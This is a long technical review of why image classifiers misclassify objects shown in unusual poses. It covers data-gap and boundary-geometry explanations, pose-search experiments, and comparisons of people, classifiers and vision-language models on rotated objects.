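To test the biased-data hypothesis, Alcorn and colleagues searched ImageNet for photographs that resembled the misleading poses. One of AlexNet's last layers turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and they used the distance between two lists to measure how different the pictures are. For each of a random selection of misleading poses, they retrieved the five nearest of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the object's class. None looked similar, which they take as support for the view that the poses are out-of-distribution.

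A photograph in the same pose could have escaped this search. AlexNet misclassifies nearly all of these poses, so its features may not reliably find the pictures that resemble them. The paper also reports no such search for poses that the classifier got right, which would have shown how closely a photograph can be expected to match a render on a plain grey background. Checking all 1,300 school bus pictures by eye would be tedious but more reliable.

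Alcorn and colleagues also searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which cover all the classes. The nearest ones sometimes belonged to the class that Inception-v3 had wrongly chosen, so a bus in a strange pose may look more like some other object than like an ordinary bus, at least to AlexNet. But the researchers picked the examples they show and do not report how often this happened.

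"Strike (with) a Pose" found that turning an object by only 8 to 10 degrees could cause errors. This is weak evidence that the models themselves are fragile, because many of the starting poses were probably missing from ImageNet too. A proper test would start from poses known to be in the training set.

### Ball-like objects

A ball looks much the same from every side, so ordinary photographs cover nearly all its orientations. If missing views cause pose failures, classifiers should do much better on balls than on buses. Alcorn and colleagues tested this by running their random search on five balls.

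| Object | Error rate on random poses |
|---|---|
| Three soccer balls | 4%, 4% and 5% |
| Volleyball | 47% |
| Ping-pong ball | 48% |
| Median of the 30 main objects | 97% |

Many of the wrong labels for the volleyball and the ping-pong ball were reasonable. Inception-v3 sometimes called the ping-pong ball a golf ball or a billiard ball, but it called the bus a punching bag.

The soccer balls put the 97% figure in context. They went through the same search procedure as the buses, and they show that the grey background, the renderer and the range of distances do not by themselves make Inception-v3 fail. Rotation is not the only cause of errors either, because the network mislabelled the volleyball and the ping-pong ball almost half the time, even though rotation hardly changes how they look.

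The balls are a weak test of the data-gap account because turning a ball leaves the picture almost unchanged. Even a very fragile network would be unlikely to change its answer, so we should expect few errors under either hypothesis. Alcorn and colleagues add that the soccer balls' black and white pattern may be easy to recognise. A better test would use objects that look different from each side but that people photograph from all sides.

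### Training sets with known gaps

Researchers can build a training set with a known gap instead of asking which poses ImageNet lacks. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022) does this with convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The study tests whether a network trained on pictures of, say, a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side will recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

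For one experiment, they rendered realistic street scenes with five car models. They divided the quarter-circle from the front of the car to its side into five viewpoints of 18 degrees each, which gave 25 combinations of car and viewpoint. They withheld five combinations, which included each car and each viewpoint exactly once, and trained networks on some or all of the other 20. The training set had 3,400 images however many combinations it included, so any improvement from adding combinations must come from variety and not from extra images.

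Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose substantially as the training set included more of the other combinations. Accuracy on new images of the combinations in the training set dropped somewhat, presumably because the task was more varied and each combination had fewer examples. Madan and colleagues found the same pattern with photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable and with handwritten digits in different positions and sizes.

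Madan and colleagues trained their networks to name both the object and the viewpoint, and their main score is the geometric mean of the two accuracies. Pose failures concern only the naming of the object. Accuracy on that task alone did not always improve with each increase in variety, which they attribute to the random choice of combinations.

With more variety, some training view is usually closer to the withheld one, and this closeness alone might explain the improvement. Madan and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, starting with the combinations nearest to the withheld ones and then adding increasingly distant ones. Accuracy still rose, so distant views help too. But the near views were present from the start, so this control does not show that a network can do without them.

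ImageNet's gap is probably wider than the ones in these experiments. The networks had seen other cars from every withheld viewpoint during training, whereas ImageNet probably has very few upside-down vehicles. In a supplementary test closer to ImageNet's case, networks trained only on views from front to side had to identify cars seen from side to back, and more variety helped again. But every car was upright, and telling five cars apart is much easier than choosing among 1,000 classes.

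### Selective and invariant units

Madan and colleagues also examined the networks' units, or artificial neurons, to see how variety helps. Each unit produces a number, called its activity, for every image. A unit is selective if it is active for one car and not for the others, and invariant if its activity for that car is the same from every viewpoint. A unit with both properties would be active for a Thunderbird seen from a side that the training images never showed.

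The researchers averaged each unit's activity for every combination of car and viewpoint, and rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1. They then found the car for which the unit was most active. If â is the unit's average activity for that car and ā its average for the others, its selectivity is

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā).

Its invariance is

I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity),

where both activities are for the preferred car, across all viewpoints. The specialisation score is √(S × I). Suppose a unit's activity for the Thunderbird ranges from 0.8 to 1.0 with an average of 0.9, and its average for the other cars is 0.1. Then S is 0.8, I is 0.8 and the score is 0.8. A unit that is fully active for the Thunderbird from the front but inactive from the side has an invariance of 0, so its score is 0 however selective it is. Units that respond to a viewpoint regardless of the car get a score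 in the same way.

As the training set became more varied, the typical specialisation score and accuracy on the withheld combinations both rose. Invariance changed more than selectivity. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. A stronger test would be to switch off the specialised units and see whether accuracy drops mainly on the withheld combinations. In *Can machine-learning models overcome biased datasets?*, an MIT article about the study, co-author Xavier Boix treats how such units arise as an open question.

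### Why nearby views are not enough

The main objection to the data-gap account is that it does not explain why networks fail on unfamiliar poses when they usually classify other photographs that differ from the training data correctly. Inception-v3, for example, can recognise a bus it was not trained on, in a street it was not trained on. ImageNet also includes photographs of vehicles from many directions, which should help somewhat in recognising a tilted one. If the network cannot use that information, the fault seems to lie in the network as well as in the photographs.

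Two of the studies above support this objection, because changing the network's design improved the results with no new photographs. In Madan and colleagues' study, some networks used mostly the same layers to name the object and the viewpoint, while others kept the two tasks separate. The separate networks did far better on withheld combinations, even with an eighth as many units. In the experiment with digits in different positions, removing the final pooling step, which combines information from different positions, cut accuracy on withheld combinations to the baseline.

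Azulay and Weiss trace part of the sensitivity to small shifts to subsampling, a step in which the network keeps only some of the positions in its internal maps. They trained a network without this step on CIFAR-10's small images, and its answers did not change when a picture shifted, even if the picture had been shrunk to a size absent from the training set. Turning an object is harder to handle than shifting it because turning can reveal sides the original picture does not show.

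Defenders of the data-gap account can reply that networks generalise from familiar views, within limits that depend on the data. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 airplanes. The training images showed some airplanes in every orientation and the rest only in a narrow range, for instance with the nose pointing down. The researchers then tested the networks on the second group, in orientations that the training images had not shown for those airplanes.

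The networks recognised these airplanes in some of the new orientations, and did better when more of the other airplanes in the training set were shown from all sides. But they improved only on orientations that look like a familiar view rotated within the picture. Halving the number of training images did not change this pattern, so a shortage of images is unlikely to explain the limit.

Cooper and colleagues use three quantities to predict which orientations a network can handle. A single rotation by some angle φ about some axis e takes an object from a familiar orientation to a new one. The first quantity, 1 − φ/180°, measures how close the two orientations are, and is 0.83 for a turn of 30 degrees. The second is |c · e|, where c is the direction of the camera and both c and e are unit vectors. It equals 1 if the axis points at the camera, so that the picture merely rotates, and 0 if the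 axis is perpendicular to c. The third compares outlines, since an airplane has much the same silhouette from above and below.

If a bus photographed from the side pitches up until it stands on end, the camera still sees the same side, rotated by 90 degrees. If the bus rolls by 90 degrees instead, the camera sees the roof or the underside. The results of Cooper and colleagues suggest that training on pictures of other vehicles in all orientations would help a network recognise the bus on end, but that the network would need pictures of the roof or underside to recognise the rolled bus. ImageNet probably has few vehicles photographed in all orientations, which may be one reason why classifiers trained on it make errors even on photographs that Engstrom and colleagues only rotated in the frame.

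This reply makes the data-gap account more precise but less simple, because what counts as a gap now depends on the network and on the other objects in the training set. It also risks making the account circular, since no result could contradict it if a pose is considered covered only when the network gets it right. Researchers therefore have to measure coverage separately from the network's accuracy, for example by counting the training pictures of the same kind of object within a fixed angle of the pose.

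### What the account predicts

If the account is right, error rates at poses covered by this measure should be about the same as on ordinary test photographs. A search restricted to those poses should also find few errors beyond those that random sampling finds. If many failures remain at covered poses, the fragile-model hypothesis becomes more plausible. There is already some reason to doubt the account, because Engstrom and colleagues found that adding random rotations and shifts to the training pictures barely improved accuracy on the worst rotations and shifts.

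The account also predicts that training on a wider range of views will reduce errors, while adding more pictures of the same views will not. Madan and colleagues' results fit this prediction on a small scale. In large collections from the web, extra pictures should help only to the extent that they include unusual views. Ten times as many pictures of upright buses, for example, should do little to help a model recognize an overturned one.

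Finally, adding the missing views to the training set should fix the errors, including those on other objects of the same kind. A network that recognises only the particular bus it was retrained on has not learned what buses look like upside down. Even if the added views fixed the errors, that would not prove that missing data was the whole cause, since extra pictures can also compensate for a weakness in the network's design.

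## Failures at poses the training data covers

Networks can misclassify objects even in poses that their training data covers. For *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), Madan, Pfister and colleagues rendered a training set that favours no pose over another, trained networks on it, and found many errors when they searched the same range of poses. The journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), presents the result as a challenge to the view that networks fail on such pictures because the pictures lie outside the training distribution. Two of the researchers, Spandan Madan and Xavier Boix, had also worked on the experiments with withheld car views.

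### A training set with every pose

The researchers took 440 3D models from ShapeNet, 40 in each of 11 categories, and rendered each one 1,000 times, which gave roughly half a million pictures. Every object had the same plain material and a constant background, so a network could not identify a category from its usual colours or surroundings.

Ten numbers describe the camera in each picture:

- three for its position, in any direction from the object and at a distance of 0.5 to 8 units
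- three for the point it looks at, which moves the object around the frame
- three for the direction it treats as up, which sets the roll
- one for its field of view, from 35 to 100 degrees.

Each scene has one to four lights, and each light adds 11 numbers for its position, aim, size and colour. For every picture, the researchers drew all these numbers uniformly at random from their ranges, so upside-down views are about as common as upright ones. They made the test pictures the same way, first with the same 440 objects and then with ten new objects per category.

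The networks made many mistakes even before any adversarial search. On new pictures of the objects they had trained on, their accuracy ranged from 58% for ViT, a transformer, to 82% for a convolutional network with anti-aliasing, a change that makes it less sensitive to image shifts. Guessing would give 9%. On objects they had not trained on, the four convolutional networks lost 5 to 8 percentage points, while the three transformers gained one point each. Memorising particular objects therefore explains little of the error.

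Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of the misclassified images and saw errors spread over all directions, roll angles and fields of view, with no clear pattern. This partly supports the data-gap account, which predicts that overturned objects will be no harder to classify than upright ones once the training set has equal numbers of both. However, the researchers judged the plots by eye, so they could have missed a modest difference.

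### From a correct view to a wrong one

Their search program, CMA-Search, starts from a picture that the network labels correctly. It draws a batch of slightly different camera settings from a Gaussian centred on the original settings, staying inside the training range, and renders a picture for each. If the network mislabels any of these pictures, the search ends. Otherwise the program uses CMA-ES, as AdvDreamer does, to move the Gaussian towards the settings that gave the correct label the lowest probability. It stops after at most 15 rounds. With ten candidates per round, the usual number for ten parameters, a search would render at most 150 pictures.

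The researchers had also tried gradient descent with a differentiable renderer, but had trouble finding errors with it. They attribute this to the small number of parameters. Sudden jumps in the loss can also make gradient descent fail. *Adversarial Robustness in Discontinuous Spaces via Alternating Sampling Descent* (Venkatesh, 2023) handles such jumps by alternating between CMA and gradient steps.

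The table lists the networks by their ordinary error rate on the objects seen in training. The success rate is the share of correctly classified starting pictures for which the search found an error. Change sizes are means, given as a percentage of the parameters' range.

| Network | Errors before the search | Camera search, success rate | Camera change | Light search, success rate | Light change |
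|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 18% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 20% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 24% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet18 | 25% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| DeiT, distilled | 36% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| DeiT | 37% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| ViT | 42% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

Each success rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting pictures, so the 8-point gap between the two networks designed to tolerate shifts could be chance, but the gap between those two and the transformers is too large to be. Tolerating shifts in the picture helps only partly, if at all.

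A camera change of 1.83% is small in most cases. Each position coordinate runs from −8 to 8, so if the percentage refers to that range, the camera moves by about 0.29 units. If it moves sideways at a distance of 4.25 units, the middle of the distance range, the view turns by about 4 degrees. At 1 unit, the view turns by 16 degrees, which a person would notice. The mean covers only successful searches, so for ResNet18 it leaves out the 29% of starting pictures for which the search found no nearby error. But the search stops at the first error, so a closer one may exist.

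Unlike the networks in which Alcorn and colleagues found errors after small turns, these had trained on pictures from the whole range of poses.

### An approximate test on photographs

Nobody can sample new pictures from ImageNet's distribution in the same way, so as an approximation, Madan and colleagues replaced the renderer with a model that generates a slightly shifted view from a single photograph. CMA-Search controlled the shift along three axes and found misclassified views near correctly classified photographs, both for a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet and for OpenAI's CLIP.

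The researchers call these views only approximately in-distribution. The view generator was not trained on ImageNet and sometimes produced blurry pictures. The researchers excluded these, but subtler flaws in the remaining pictures could still cause errors. They give examples from the test instead of a success rate. The journal version also reports failures on Co3D, a collection of videos in which the camera circles real objects.

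Ordinary video makes it possible to compare views of an object without a view generator. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time* (Shankar, 2021), a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on labelled video changes its confidence substantially between neighbouring frames that look almost identical to people. Frames can also differ in blur and in the object's own movement, so camera position is only one possible cause.

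### The ground-truth boundary theory

Madan and colleagues explain the nearby errors with what they call the ground-truth boundary theory. The true labels divide the space of possible inputs into regions, and a network has to learn the boundaries between them. According to the theory, when each input consists of very many numbers, most inputs lie close to a true boundary. A network that places the boundary slightly wrong will therefore have errors close to most inputs.

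The theory comes from experiments and proofs with artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search restricted to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. That is very close for this space, where the two nearest of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

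They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier for the spheres. If its accuracy on the inner sphere is p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For an accuracy of 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the limit is 0.10. For an accuracy of 99.99999% it is 0.23. Making the classifier 100,000 times less likely to err only slightly more than doubles the distance.

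The limit exists because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. Even if all the errors surround one pole, they must extend almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface, so most points are close to an error. More data can still remove the errors. A simpler network in the same study learned a perfect boundary from 50 million training points. With only a million, it had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but 325 of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the correct range.

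Madan and colleagues built a similar task from two cubes. In one class, every coordinate of a point is a random number between −10 and 10, and in the other it is between 20 and 40. A single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. Neural networks learned the task with over 99% accuracy, yet CMA-Search found an error near almost every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. The training set had to be almost 100 times larger in 100 dimensions than in 20 before networks began to resist the search. In 500 dimensions, 10 million points were not enough. Adding 20,000 errors found by the search to 100,000 training points in 100 dimensions did not help.

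The geometry of the cubes explains part of this. In a 100-dimensional cube 20 units wide, a random point lies on average 0.1 units from the nearest face, because at least one of its coordinates is likely to be close to an end of its range. Nearly every point is close to some part of the edge of its class, but the edge is so large that hardly any training points lie near any given part of it. In 20 dimensions, the chance that every coordinate of a random point exceeds 9 is about 1 in 10²⁶. Such a point counts as in-distribution, but no training set will include one.

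The researchers compared the boundary theory with a rival theory that a poorly constrained network has isolated spikes of error throughout the space. They mapped networks' predictions on flat slices through the starting points. The errors formed continuous regions near the edge of the class, as expected under the boundary theory.

They also investigated why some networks were robust. They chose one such network, trained on 100,000 points in 20 dimensions, and varied one source of randomness at a time.

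| What changed | Mean success rate of the search |
|---|---|
| Only the search's own random choices | 14% |
| Randomness in the training procedure | 22% |
| The sample of training points | 8% |
| The network's initial weights | 99% |

The same training points could thus produce a robust network or one with errors near almost every point, depending on the initial weights. The researchers had picked an unusually robust network, so training from new initial weights probably just produced an ordinary one. Even so, the data alone did not determine the outcome, which contradicts a strict version of the data-gap account.

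### Applying the theory to poses

The theory is less convincing for poses. A chair remains a chair from every camera position, so the space that CMA-Search explores contains no true boundary between classes. A boundary could exist only in the space of images, where a picture of a chair comes close to a picture of something else. Madan and colleagues could not repeat their maps for the rendered objects because the boundary between two categories of picture is hard to define, so their evidence that the errors lie near a true boundary comes only from the cubes.

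The mathematical results also do not fully support the theory. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proved that most points are close to an error if the classifier makes any appreciable number of errors. They did not prove that most points are close to another class, and in both artificial tasks a wide gap separates the classes. In 100 dimensions, the two cubes are 100 units apart at their nearest corners. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images may have much more structure than points on a sphere.

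Another geometric explanation is that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, the thin surface that contains real data within the space of all possible images. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that a network can classify points on the manifold well and still misclassify points just off it. This may hold for pixel attacks, but CMA-Search changes only the camera or the lights and keeps their settings within the training range, so its images never leave the manifold of such renders. These results show that a network can misclassify images close to ones it classifies correctly, even without any mismatch between training and test images.

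### The argument from ordinary test error

Perhaps the networks' high error rate is enough to explain the search results. ResNet18 misclassified 25% of the random test views, so the chance of at least one error in ten independent random views is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. A search that tests up to 150 views would almost always find an error if it could draw them from the whole range.

The table of results supports this argument. The networks with the highest test error are also the easiest to mislead by moving the camera, and the two rankings are almost the same. Misleading these networks also tends to take smaller changes. The search thus seems to measure much the same weakness as the test error, and a network with 1% error might do far better against it.

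But the calculation does not apply directly to nearby views, because they are not independent. Two views a degree apart are almost the same picture, so if the network is right about one, it is usually right about the other. Ten such views provide little more information than one. If all the errors were in one part of the range, the network would correctly classify every view near a starting picture elsewhere, and CMA-Search would have to search far from that picture to find an error, or would fail.

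If a network failed to recognise a chair from a quarter of all directions, and those directions formed a single round patch, the patch would extend 60 degrees from its centre. A random correct direction would be 47 degrees from the patch's edge on average. The camera changes in the study turn the view by only about 4 degrees at a medium distance. The comparison is rough, because it counts only successful searches and because the real search can also change the roll, distance and framing. Even so, a 25% error rate alone does not explain why errors are this close to most correct views. The errors must form many small patches, or long and ragged ones, among the correct views.

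High dimension could explain short distances in pixel space. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) derives the distance for a classifier with a flat boundary. If random noise of standard deviation σ in every input value causes errors at a rate μ, the nearest error is at distance

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the distance d to the nearest error is 0.23, whatever the number of dimensions. The noise added to a small picture with 3,072 pixel values has a typical total size of 5.54, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is. The neural networks tested in the paper came close to this prediction, so their adversarial examples were no closer than their errors in noise would suggest.

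A pose has only six numbers. With the same σ and error rate, a typical random change would have a size of 0.24, and the nearest error would be almost as far away, at 0.23. An ordinary error rate and geometry therefore explain much less about pose failures than about pixel failures. They leave unexplained why a small camera movement, which changes many pixels at once, crosses so many of the network's learned boundaries.

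The right baseline for CMA-Search is a random sample of views from the same small neighbourhood. If the classifier gets 5% of the views within 4 degrees of a correctly classified one wrong, trying a few dozen at random would usually find an error, and CMA-Search would add little. If it gets only one in 10,000 wrong, the search has found an error that ordinary testing would miss.

### How densely half a million pictures cover the poses

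Sampling every pose with equal probability does not guarantee that every pose has close neighbours in the training set. If orientations are spread evenly, the share of them within an angle θ of a given one is

(θ − sin θ) / π,

with θ in radians. The table applies this to the 1,000 renders of each object and the 40,000 of each category.

| Angle from a given orientation | Share of all orientations | Expected renders of the same object | Expected renders in the same category |
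|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.028% | 0.3 | 11 |
| 20° | 0.22% | 2.2 | 90 |
| 30° | 0.75% | 7.5 | 300 |

Within 10 degrees of a test pose, the training set usually has no picture of the same object. It has about 11 pictures of the category, nearly all of other objects, and these also vary in distance, position in the frame and lighting. This is much better than ImageNet's coverage of overturned buses, but it may still be too sparse for the network to learn every pose well. A defender of the data-gap account can argue that the study removed the bias in the poses but not the shortage of examples.

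Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, is robust if the training examples lie densely enough on the data manifold. Neural networks have no such guarantee, as the effect of initial weights on the cubes illustrates. But rendering ten or a hundred times as many views of the same objects would test how much of the problem is a shortage of examples. If the search's success rate fell in proportion to the ordinary error rate, there would be less reason to think the networks have a separate weakness.

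### Whether the objects remain recognisable

Some of the errors may be on pictures that no viewer could label. Without textures, only an object's outline and shading indicate its category. An untextured table seen from straight above looks like a rectangle, and a network that labels it correctly may have guessed. A slight camera movement could easily change a guess, but that would be little evidence of how the network classifies a clear view of a table.

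An object's size in the picture could also make it hard to recognise. As in the experiment behind the 97% figure, the frame covers a wider area at greater distances, but here the field of view also varies. At the object's centre, the frame is 0.32 units wide for the closest camera with the narrowest field of view, and 19 units wide for the farthest camera with the widest. An object that just fills the first frame takes up a sixtieth of the width of the second, or less than 4 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide. Such extremes are rare, but a camera at 2 units with a 50-degree field of view and one at 6 units with an 85-degree field still give a sixfold difference in size. Madan and colleagues chose the ranges to keep objects fully visible and not too small, but the ranges cannot achieve both aims at both extremes. However, if tiny objects caused most of the errors, errors should be more common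 at large distances and wide fields of view, and the researchers saw no clear pattern of that kind.

The objection also depends on the starting picture. If a person can recognise the object in it, a movement of 2 or 3 degrees will rarely hide the object, so the network's error is a real failure. If the starting picture is already ambiguous, the new label may be as reasonable as the old one. The network's confidence in its original answer would help separate these cases, and asking people to label both pictures would be a more direct test.

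## Whether people recognise objects in these poses

In a search over poses, the correct label depends only on the object, so a school bus is labelled "school bus" from every angle. If the camera is so close to the bumper that nobody could tell the bus from a van, a classifier that answers "minivan" is still marked wrong, although a person might give the same answer.

This problem affects every account of pose failures. Under the rules of Brown and colleagues, a picture is an adversarial example only if human judges agree on what it shows. More training data can teach a network what an overturned bus looks like, but can't supply information that a picture lacks. Some of the errors that Madan and colleagues found close to correctly classified views may involve ambiguous pictures.

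### Unfamiliar views and uninformative ones

An odd pose can make an object hard to recognise because the viewer has rarely seen it that way, or because the pose hides the parts that identify it. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) found errors of both kinds among the mistakes of a large network, Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. The network mistook a hammerhead shark for another kind of shark in poses that hid the head, an error Abbas and Deny think people would certainly make too. It also mistook a tank for a shield, a cannon for a harp or a guillotine, and a chair for a plough, errors they think people would avoid. They based both judgements on their own inspection of the pictures, not on a test with other people.

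*Dynamic Object Comprehension* (2022), a proposal for scoring vision systems, gives a simpler example. A system that must tell cubes from longer boxes is shown a picture of a box seen exactly end-on. The picture fits both labels, so a system that answers "box" is right by luck, and the paper argues that the answer should not count as correct. By the same reasoning, "cube" should not count as an error. Such pictures also limit any classifier's accuracy. If one picture in ten fits two labels equally well, the best possible classifier will average 95%.

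Unlike a classifier given a single image, a robot can look at an ambiguous object again from another position. In *Active Perception for Ambiguous Objects Classification* (2021), the robot estimates how ambiguous its view is and, if necessary, moves its camera to a position that should give a clearer one.

Alcorn and colleagues argue that their odd poses should get correct labels because they show objects from known classes. But in their conclusion they call assigning an arbitrary pose to a class "an ill-posed task", presumably because some poses do not determine the class. Both statements can be true if most of their poses show enough of the object and some do not, but they don't estimate how many are uninformative.

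Relatively few random views hide one end of an object. If a shark's head is out of sight whenever the camera is within 20 degrees of directly behind its tail, the head is hidden from (1 − cos 20°)/2, or 3%, of all directions. But a search moves towards views for which the classifier gives the correct label a low probability, and a view without the head is likely to be one of them. The worst pose that a search finds is therefore more likely to be uninformative than a random pose.

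### People and networks on the same pictures

Ollikka and colleagues tested people directly. They obtained 3D models of 51 objects in ImageNet classes, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a backpack, and avoided objects that look the same from all sides or have no clear upright pose. They rendered each object without a background, upright and in 180 random rotations, and gave the pictures to the same EfficientNet that Abbas and Deny had examined. For each object they kept one upright picture, one rotated picture that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and one rotated picture that it had mislabelled. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set of 147 pictures has 51 upright, 51 rotated and correctly labelled, and 45 rotated and mislabelled.

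For each picture, people chose between the correct label and a wrong one. The wrong label was the one EfficientNet had given or, if EfficientNet had been right, usually its second choice. For one picture of the canoe, the options were "canoe" and "toaster".

The 24 observers were students in Finland, aged 19 to 54. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds (ms) and half for 150 ms. A flickering checkerboard followed immediately, to interrupt further processing of the picture, and then the two labels appeared. Each person saw 49 pictures, with each object in only one pose, because recognising an object once makes it easier to recognise in another pose. They also saw the same pictures with the labels for as long as they liked, which was 2 seconds on average.

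The researchers gave the same choices to seven vision-language models and to five image classifiers that were among the most robust in Abbas and Deny's tests. For the classifiers, they compared the scores of the two labels and ignored the other 998 classes.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
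| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones. Twelve people each saw 32 rotated pictures and got 98.9% right, making about four errors in total. The classifiers' average accuracy dropped by more than 30 percentage points, and even the best of them, SWAG, fell from 100% to 70.1%. The classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100% on renders of objects within 10 degrees of upright, so the use of rendered pictures did not cause the drop.

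Guessing would give 50%, which makes the low scores look better than they are. If an observer knows the answer for a share k of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the expected score is k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 67.1% then corresponds to a k of about 34%, and a score of 98.9% to about 98%. The formula doesn't quite fit the classifiers, because the wrong option was one that another network had favoured, and on some pictures they probably preferred it too rather than guessing. Claude 3 Opus scored below 50%, perhaps because an answer that matched neither option counted as wrong.

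It is unclear why Gemini did so well. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that it may be able to check each label against the picture, as a person can, or that its training data may include more rotated objects. The 3D models were available online, so the data may have included these same objects. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's score on the 45 harder pictures from 95% to 91%, still far above the classifiers' 54.2%.

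The two-choice task is a good test of whether EfficientNet's errors were real. For the 45 pictures it mislabelled, people were offered its answer as one of the choices and nearly always rejected it. The task is less informative about whether they could have named the object unaided, because someone who can't identify a canoe from an odd angle may still be able to rule out a toaster. The labels can also help people reinterpret what they see, so someone who didn't recognise a rotated stretcher might do so after reading the words "stretcher" and "matchstick".

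### The choice of pictures

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the test because a neural network, EfficientNet, had mislabelled them. Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the comparison against networks, which tend to make the same errors. They therefore left EfficientNet out of the comparison and separately analysed the 51 rotated pictures it had labelled correctly. With unlimited time, people were nearly 100% accurate on these pictures, while the classifiers averaged 80.0% and SWAG scored 82%.

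If anything, this check favours the networks, since it keeps only pictures that a network classified correctly. Weighting the two groups of pictures gives an estimate for ordinary random rotations. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, based on earlier tests with other objects. The classifiers' average would then be 0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2%, or about 76%. The gap between people and classifiers is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but still large.

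Comparing the two groups of pictures also tests whether ambiguity caused the failures. If EfficientNet had failed on the 45 pictures because they hid the identifying parts, people should have done worse on them too. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, whether they had unlimited time or only a glance. The five classifiers scored 26 points lower on those 45 pictures than on the other 51, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32 points lower, and GPT-4o scored 18 points lower. The two Gemini models each scored less than 5 points lower. Most of these failures were therefore not due to a lack of information in the picture.

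This conclusion applies to failures among random rotations. Ollikka and colleagues describe their selection as hardly adversarial because they did not search for the worst pose. People might do worse on the poses that ViewFool or CMA-Search finds.

### Whether people and networks make the same errors

At 40 ms, people scored about as well on rotated objects as the classifiers did, but they may have failed on different pictures. To find out, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency. For any two observers, c_obs is the share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong. Some of this agreement is due to chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share is

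c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

κ is 0 if two observers agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time should agree on 58% of the pictures by chance, counting those they both get right and those they both get wrong. If they actually agree on 79%, κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.5.

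The classifiers' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the errors people made at 40 ms. Part of this difference may be noise in the human data. Nobody saw all 96 rotated pictures under time pressure, so the researchers combined three people's answers to make each human observer. Answers given after a 40 ms glance are also partly guesses, and random errors don't consistently match anyone else's.

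A study with more trials per person makes noise a less likely explanation. In *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks* (Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues, 2024), 15 people sorted pictures of 176 rotated objects into categories after seeing each one for 200 ms. People's errors were moderately consistent with those of other people, but had little consistency with the networks' errors. If people's errors were only noise, they would not agree with each other either. People were more accurate than the networks, but accuracy fell similarly for both as the objects turned, and was particularly low for views from the top or bottom.

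Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see a picture briefly rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on details. In their test, most people recognised a rotated stretcher that all the classifiers labelled a matchstick, perhaps because the stretcher's legs look like matches. The classifiers correctly labelled a jellyfish that most people took for a lampshade. These are a few examples picked by eye, and the researchers note that a proper test would vary the objects' texture separately from their structure.

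### What extra viewing time does

Many of the pictures that people got wrong when they saw them for 40 ms show an object, such as a corkscrew or a violin, with its long axis pointing at the viewer. Others hide a distinctive detail, such as the face of a watch. With unlimited time, people got nearly all of them right. A hidden part can therefore make an object slow to recognise without making the picture ambiguous, at least when people choose between only two labels.

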